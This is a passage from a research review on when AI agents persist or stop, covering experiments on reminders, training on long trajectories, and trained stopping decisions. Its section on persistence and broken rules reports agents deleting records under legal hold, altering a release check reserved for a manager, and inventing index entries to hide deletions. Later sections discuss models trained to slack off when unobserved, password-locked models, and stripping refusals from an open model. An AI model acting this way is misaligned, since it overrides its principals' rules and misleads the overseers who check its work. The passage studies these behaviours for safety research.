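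In the second experiment, agents that already had the facts and a permitted next step received reminders. A general reminder to review unfinished matters led to no useful action in six attempts, split between Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. A reminder that mentioned following up, retrying and trying another permitted approach led to action in two of six attempts, but only one succeeded. In the other, Gemini had to resolve a conflict between an inspection and a pickup. It received the reminder on day 15, made its inquiry on day 22, the last day allowed, and carried out the solution on day 27, which was too late.

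The two experiments suggest that an agent can stall in one place because it lacks a fact and in another because it doesn't follow through, and that a reminder is a poor substitute for a plan with dates. They don't show that facts work better than reminders in general, because they involved different failures and only a handful of attempts.

In the third experiment, Zhang and colleagues planted the false belief themselves. They gave Qwen3-Max a note saying that it could not contact anyone, when the actual rules allowed inquiries but no commitments. The model made a permitted inquiry in 5 of 60 attempts with this note, 8 of 60 when the note was reworded without changing its meaning, and all 60 when the note was corrected. It made no contact in 360 further attempts where a ban was real. However, spelling out the permission is unusually direct help, and an agent on its own would first have to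 suspect that its note was wrong.

### The four conditions compared

These results can fill in the two-by-two table that separates whether an agent keeps working from whether it can work productively. The PushBench figures combine all three models and list scanning before work units. The MettleBench figures are for GPT-5.4.

| | Ability unchanged | Ability changed |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness unchanged | PushBench, standard controller: 20% and 0% | PushBench with general memory: 40% and 28%. OptionWorld with missing facts: from no successes to three out of three at two of three points.* |
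| Willingness changed | PushBench, gated: 25% and 0%. MettleBench, continuing: 62%. Restarting when the agent quits, in the replays by Zheng and colleagues: 4.4 and 3.5 points higher. | PushBench with tracking: 73% and 35%. MettleBench, rewinding: 88%.* |

An asterisk marks a condition that nobody appears to have tested on the leading models of late 2026 over tasks lasting many hours. The lower left cell has no asterisk because Cole and colleagues raised Claude Opus 5.5's scores by stating a longer time limit, and Hu and colleagues ran recent models under a stop hook, though without a comparison group. The two PushBench figures on the right do not isolate the effect of forbidding a stop, because the memory systems and the tracking controller also differ in the kind of help they give. Isolating that effect would require running a model such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra on day-long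 tasks with the same record of progress in every run and a stop hook in half of them.

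## Whether persistence can be trained in, and what it does to risk

A stop hook makes an agent persist only in the harness that contains it, but training could make the model itself more persistent. Most of the experiments so far changed the model's instructions or harness and left the model unchanged. Training would give a cleaner measure of how much early stopping hurts performance if it changed only the agent's willingness to continue, but in practice the agent's ability tends to change too.

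### Learning from longer examples

In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) trained four versions of a small model, Qwen3-8B, to imitate 59,407 records of a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, completing tasks by typing commands. The four versions learned from only the first 4,096, 8,192, 12,288 and 16,384 tokens of each record, respectively (4K, 8K, 12K and 16K for short). Each version then attempted every task in Terminal-Bench 1.0 eight times.

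| | 4K | 8K | 12K | 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 78 | 97 | 111 | 110 |
| Tasks solved at least once | 24 | 25 | 29 | 26 |
| Tasks solved in at least six of eight attempts | 4 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Successes without any error message | 17 | 25 | 29 | 27 |
| Successes after at least one error message | 61 | 72 | 82 | 83 |
| Hours of training | 10 | 22 | 35 | 51 |

Training on longer examples helped up to 12K. Extending them to 16K took another 15 hours of training and did not improve results overall, as successes rose on 11 tasks and fell on 13. Dang and colleagues describe a shift in persistence, in which the 4K version tended to end its run after an error, the 12K version kept working productively, and the 16K version often continued when it should have stopped. Successful runs averaged 10.8 rounds of commands at 12K and 12.7 at 16K.

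The versions trained on shortened records likely stopped early because the cuts removed the endings of long tasks. About two thirds of the records ran past 8K tokens, so the only completed tasks in the shortened data were short ones.

The table is weaker evidence that longer examples specifically teach recovery. Between 4K and 16K, successes after an error rose by 36%, but successes without one rose by 59%. Dang and colleagues also checked the runs on 36 tasks by hand to see whether the agent had avoided the task's main pitfall or had hit it and repaired the damage. Successes with a repair went from 27 at 4K to 38, 41 and 42, and those without from 42 to 53, 56 and 54. By this count, the share of successes that involved a repair rose slightly, from 39% to 44%. Both counts leave out failed runs, so they don't show what share of its errors each version repaired.

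A task to modernise an old Fortran program is better evidence, because the program always fails to build at first, so every success includes a repair. The 4K version succeeded twice in eight attempts, the 8K and 12K versions three times each, and the 16K version seven times. The 16K runs were also shorter on average than the 8K runs (12.9 rounds against 15.5), so the model was repairing the program better, not just trying more often.

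Results on a web-scraping task were more mixed, with 2, 8, 3 and 5 successes as the examples got longer. The 4K version never recovered after it had seen the bug. It treated the bug as acceptable, corrected a report based on the bad data but not the data itself, or spent the rest of its budget on an unrelated error. Four of the 16K version's five successes came after it had seen the bug, one of them after 22 rounds. But in several of its failures, it had already written a working script, noticed a small formatting fault, and then got stuck correcting it or broke the script.

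Dang and colleagues give a task in the text editor Vim as another case of over-persistence, or continuing when further work does harm. The 8K version solved it five times and averaged 13 rounds, while the 16K version solved it three times and averaged 23. A difference of two successes could easily be chance, though. The 4K version averaged 28 rounds on the same task, so it does not appear to have quit early.

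We therefore can't work out from the rise from 78 to 111 successes how many successes had been lost to early stopping. In the later parts of a record, the stronger model finds errors, checks its work and changes its plan, so a model that imitates them learns both to continue and what to do next. Running the 4K version with a stop hook would have helped to separate the effects of these two lessons. On the web-scraping task, at least, more time would probably have done little to help an agent that thought the bug was acceptable.

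Training on long examples does not seem to make over-persistence unavoidable. Dang and colleagues also trained a model on 8K cuts first and then on longer cuts of the records whose later parts it could already predict best. With three quarters of the eligible records, this raised successes at 16K from 110 to 126. A version that went through both stages with all the eligible records reached 123, so most of the gain came from the order of the training or the extra passes through the data, though Dang and colleagues credit the selection. Selection may have helped more with wasted effort. On one task that both versions solved every time, the model trained on the most predictable half took 9.9 rounds, compared with 17.5 for the ordinary 16K model.

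### Training the decision to stop

*Thinking vs. Doing* (Shen, Bai and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in web agents trained on their own successful runs under different step limits. Without training, the model (Gemma 3 12B) completed 55.8% of a set of tasks on real websites. Training with a limit of 10 steps raised this to 59.1%, while a limit of 30 lowered it to 45.2% because the agent explored aimlessly. Raising the limit gradually from 10 to 30 gave the best result, 64.8%. In a smaller experiment, an agent trained with a limit of five steps often stopped too soon even when it was later allowed many more. The limit also determined which successful runs the agent learned from, so these results also can't separate effects on skill from effects on persistence.

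One result looks more like a change in persistence alone. *Interaction as Intelligence Part II*, a 2025 paper on training agents with occasional human guidance, compares a trained agent with GLM-4.5, a model from the same series. The two scored about the same for the first four hours, but the trained agent kept improving until the sixteenth hour. However, the human guidance may have taught it skills that only matter late in a task.

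Rewards can train an agent to fit its effort to a budget. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, trained small models on coding tasks and told them at every turn how much of their budget remained. Some models earned a reward only for success, while others also lost reward for overspending. The penalized models stayed within budget more often and solved more tasks within it. Both groups had the same starting model, tasks and training method, so the penalty must explain the difference. But the penalty trains restraint, and an agent can also meet a tight budget by working more efficiently.

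The clearest separation between deciding when to stop and being able to do the work comes from a simulated medical interview. *CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) used one model to ask a patient questions and another to make the diagnosis, and kept both fixed. It trained only a third model, which decided when to stop asking. The training examples were pairs of conversations that were identical except for the last question and answer. In one, the last answer had made a correct diagnosis much more likely, so the right decision was to stop. In the other, the last question and answer were less useful, so the right decision was to continue.

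Before training, the third model rarely chose to stop, whatever the patient had revealed. Ordinary training on examples of good stopping points only taught it to stop once a conversation got long. After training on the pairs, it stopped close to the moments when the diagnosis became reliable. One version made the right choice on 85% of new test conversations, up from 57% for the untrained model, and the method led to more correct diagnoses than asking a fixed number of questions. This supports the view that knowing when to stop is a separate skill that training can improve. An interview of at most 20 questions is much shorter than a day of programming, though, and a programming agent also has to judge its own work.

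Few developers seem to train agents directly on when to stop. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of systems in which one model directs several others, found no study in its pool that trained the directing model to decide when to stop. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, leave the agent unchanged and train a separate monitor to end runs that are likely to fail.

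### Persistence and broken rules

Sometimes an agent ought to stop with the task unfinished. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, gave agents three tasks that they could complete only by breaking a documented rule. One was to bring a store of records under its size limit, which the agent could do only by deleting records under a legal hold. Another was to release a program that the release manager had not approved. The third was to send a partner a customer list that included people whose details the privacy policy did not allow the agent to share. In each task, the agent could instead stop and report the problem.

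Lee and colleagues induced persistence with two kinds of prompt. They added a line to the task instructing the agent to see it through. The agent also received a system message to reread the request and keep going each time it tried to stop before reaching the goal, up to six times. The models, tools, tasks and rules stayed the same. The comparison runs already put some pressure on models to persist, because the standard agent software also included an instruction to keep working until the task was complete.

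With the added prompts, agents across the four models broke a rule in 58.3% of runs, up from 29.2%. The table also shows what happened when a simulated user questioned the persistent agent.

| Model | Without added persistence | With added persistence | With added persistence and a questioning user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 47.9% | 79.2% | 52.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 33.3% | 72.9% | 33.3% |
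| gpt-oss-20b | 35.4% | 54.2% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0% | 27.1% | 2.1% |
| All four | 29.2% | 58.3% | 31.8% |

Many of the violations were flagrant. Agents changed the main setting in the file that controlled the release check, even though the setting was marked there as one that only the release manager could change. One agent deleted records under the legal hold, then added invented entries to the index to make it seem that the records existed.

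The questioning user asked at each checkpoint whether the agent was confident in what it had just done, and why. A user who instead said "I trust you" and told the agent to keep going made little difference. The three open models broke a rule in 65.3% of runs with that user and 68.8% with no user. Asking the agent to write down the basis for each decision also helped. With no user present, this instruction lowered the violation rate from 51.4% to 35.4% across the three models tested with it, though it made no difference to gpt-oss-20b.

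These figures come from tasks in which stopping was the only safe choice, and agents were told up to six times to keep going. They don't show how often a persistent agent would break rules in ordinary work, where most tasks have a permitted solution. Some of the rise may also be due to obedience more than persistence, since an agent may take repeated orders to finish as permission to override the rule.

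The same prompts made agents more useful on problems they could solve. On ten hard optimisation problems, the share of runs with a valid solution rose from 60.0% to 78.9%. A developer who adds such prompts to improve performance may therefore also get more violations, and won't see them if the benchmark has no rules to break.

Trained persistence might have different effects from prompted persistence, and Lee and colleagues do not claim that the two are the same. Some evidence suggests that training can do similar harm. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that further training on harmless agent tasks made models more successful but also more willing to carry out harmful requests. That study didn't isolate persistence, so the models may have become more compliant in general.

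### Whether weak misaligned models would stay weak

Researchers sometimes train models to misbehave so they can study how to detect or correct the misbehavior. One argument that this is safe is that the models are too weak to cause serious harm, even if someone stole them or used them carelessly. The argument is sound only if the weakness would last, which is more likely if the model lacks skill than if it only stops too soon.

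In some cases the weakness is clearly one of disposition. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained a version of Qwen3-8B to be lazy. When its instructions say that nobody will review its answers, it completes only 25% to 60% of the items on a list. It was trained to complete the whole list when the instructions say that someone will review them. Changing the instructions should therefore be enough to remove this weakness.

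Such weakness may be fragile, because training can easily bring out what a model can already do. Kane and colleagues cite earlier work on "password-locked" models, which hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. After a small amount of training, the models showed the ability without the password. Kane and colleagues' own experiments tested bad behaviour instead of ability. They trained models on 450 examples that openly showed a bad behaviour, updating only 5% of the trainable parameters. Four of the five misaligned models then showed their own hidden behaviour nearly as strongly as after full training, but did not pick up the other models' behaviours as easily. The exception was laziness, which even the lazy model was slow to show.

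Persistence prompts can also change behaviour without any training, as the results on rule-breaking show. A model can do harm without being good at long tasks, because deleting protected records takes only a few commands.

A research model built from Qwen3-8B will probably not be much more capable than Qwen3-8B itself, which anyone can download. This is a strong reason not to worry about small models built on public ones, but it does not apply to a misaligned version of a company's unreleased frontier model.

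*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) calls the risk of misuse from its findings modest because creating a coherently misaligned model already requires deliberate training on bad data, and because the findings are more useful to defenders than to attackers. Both reasons would still apply if the models turned out to be easy to strengthen.

The best measurement on this side comes from *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). Before releasing its open model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained it to be as dangerous as possible, using its own reinforcement-learning methods and simulating an attacker with a computing budget of over a million dollars. Refusal rates fell to nearly zero without much loss of ability. In biology, removing refusals and training with a web browser accounted for most of the improvement.

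Training in hacking produced far less improvement. After practising on 264 security puzzles, the model improved only slightly on professional-level puzzles, within the margin of error. Without hints, it solved none of the tasks that required a series of attacks on a simulated network. Wallace and colleagues found that many of its failures were common to agents in general, such as misusing tools, wasting time on slow commands, giving up too soon and guessing, or dropping promising approaches.

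Giving up too soon looks like a problem of disposition, and this training should have rewarded the model for persisting whenever persistence led to a solution. The training barely helped, which suggests either that the model lacked the skill to benefit from continuing or that the habit of giving up was harder to remove than refusals. The model had already been trained extensively as an agent, so it may already have made most of the easy gains. A research model without that training could have more room to improve.

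A better harness could also fix some failures that look like a lack of skill, as progress tracking did on the PushBench backlogs where agents had scored zero. A score of zero in a simple harness is therefore poor evidence that a model is harmless.

Suppose a misaligned research model completes 5% of a set of dangerous tasks. Dang and colleagues' longer examples raised successes by 42%, which would bring the model to about 7%. In PaperBench, the largest proportional gain from removing the option to stop was a little over threefold, which would bring it to about 16%. The tracking controller multiplied success on PushBench's scanning tasks by about 3.6, which would bring it to 18%. These ratios come from different tasks and may not carry over, but they suggest that a model with a success rate this low in a good harness would probably still fail most of the time if someone made it more persistent.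 This would be much less certain for a model that already completes 30%.

Even a low success rate matters to an attacker who can keep trying. A model that succeeds on 5% of independent attempts has a 92% chance of at least one success in 50. Real attempts are not independent, since a model tends to fail at the same hard step each time. Wallace and colleagues estimated that their model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional-level set. They thought an attacker searching code in private could feasibly make that many attempts, but that needing so many would deter an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

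None of this directly measures how much stronger a misaligned research model could become. Kane and colleagues did not test how well their models perform long tasks, and OpenAI's model was built for misuse by people and had no hidden misaligned behaviour. A direct test would run a misaligned model and the ordinary model it came from on the same long tasks, first as they are, then with a stop hook and good record-keeping, and finally after brief training on successful long runs. It should also check whether the misalignment survives that training. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) edited models' weights to stop them refusing requests. One kind of ordinary further training then undid 69% of the effect on average, and another undid only 2%. Training a misaligned model to persist might therefore make it both more capable and less misaligned.
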